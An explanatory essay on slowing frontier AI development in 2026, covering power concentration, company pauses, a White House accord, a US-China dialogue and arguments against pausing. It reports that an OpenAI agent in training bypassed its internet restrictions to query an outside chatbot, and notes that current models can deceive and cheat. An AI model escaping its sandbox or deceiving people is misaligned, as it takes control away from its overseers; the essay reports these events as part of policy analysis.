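The value of a delay depends on how people use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now because today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers. This is a good reason to slow down now, but it also implies that a pause stops being useful once researchers have learned what they can from existing models.

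### Who would hold the power?

Davidson and colleagues argue that the route AI takes also affects who controls it.

| What drives the explosion | Who controls it | Countries most likely to be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | The United States |
| Software and better chips | The same owners, with influence from companies in the chip supply chain | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
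| Software, better chips and many more chips | All of these, plus owners of mines, power stations and factories | All of these, plus China, the Gulf states and others |

One company could pull far ahead on its own if software is enough, but if progress also needs new chips, a Dutch or Taiwanese company can refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues think that an explosion requiring huge numbers of new factories might favour authoritarian countries that can build quickly, so spreading power more widely isn't always safer.

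Software advances have evidently been hard to keep exclusive, which seems to count against the first row. As of May 2026, open models, which anyone can download, were only four months behind the best closed ones. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

But as progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a much larger gap in quality. Near the end of the accelerating path, a four-month lead would be a gap of about 25 times. The comparison also covers only models that companies have released, and the leader in a software explosion would have good reason not to release its best model. Even with identical software, a follower with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. The open-model lag is therefore good evidence that power is fairly widely spread today,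 but weak evidence that it would stay that way.

Concentrating AI development in fewer teams usually lowers the risk of disaster in the racing model. But it can also weaken the checks between companies, governments and branches of government, which Chan and colleagues warn work only while none of them can vastly out-think the others. A rival country might also attack first if it expected to fall permanently behind.

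### What companies and governments have tried

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent in training that had bypassed its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

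Anthropic says its delay did not follow an accident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the weights, and his view that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, losing six weeks of progress would leave a company's software about 20% behind where it would have been. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. But it has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others, which may slow it down for longer than the delay.

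Anthropic ties better security and monitoring to its existing threshold for self-improvement, which is a doubled rate of progress that plausibly comes from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive asks for a law that would bind every leading developer and let regulators block a dangerous model's training or internal use as well as its release. OpenAI, by contrast, has not said what role governments should play or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules, according to UA.News.

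Amodei hopes that good examples will also spread without a law, through a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into the race for superintelligence by racing in order to lead on safety. The racing model partly supports this objection. With µ = 2, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a fifth team raises the risk from 50% to 60%. But the model doesn't include the effect Amodei is counting on, in which one team's example changes how the others behave.

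Governments have so far relied on promises and talks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Because the accord is voluntary, it can help companies that already want to be careful, but it doesn't remove the advantage of cutting corners.

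A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Such a channel can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit either side's research. A treaty that limited research would have to deal with secret violations, which are much easier to commit with software than with data centres.

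Some people want to go much further. Mowshowitz reports that the AI Futures Project favours an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and that Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI down can lead to deaths by delaying medical treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would lead to treatments that save a million people a year, and a pause delays them by six months. The delay would then lead to 500,000 deaths. To save more lives than that on average, the pause would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people by more than 5 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a reduction of less than a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough. Much of the disagreement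 about slowing down is therefore about how likely the worst outcomes are and how much a pause would do to prevent them.

A pause that only some countries observe could also let the others get ahead. Amodei gives this as one reason he considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". With a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers, American companies could take several six-week delays and stay ahead, but they would lose their lead in a two-year pause unless China paused too.

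Critics also accuse Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, in which a company shapes the rules of its industry to protect itself from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this accusation in 2025. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he doesn't say where the line is, so smaller companies can't tell whether they would be affected. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this argument is happening in public and most people are wary of the industry.

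Both sides of the debate over slowing AI development have money at stake. The journalist Reed Albergotti points out that a slower race would save the leading laboratories from spending ever more on each new model. Jensen Huang, who opposes a slowdown, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims carefully, but we can't tell from them which side is right.

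Competitors that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law, since a court could treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A law that applied to everyone would avoid this problem, but Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use that power against every company except a favourite, and so choose who wins the race.
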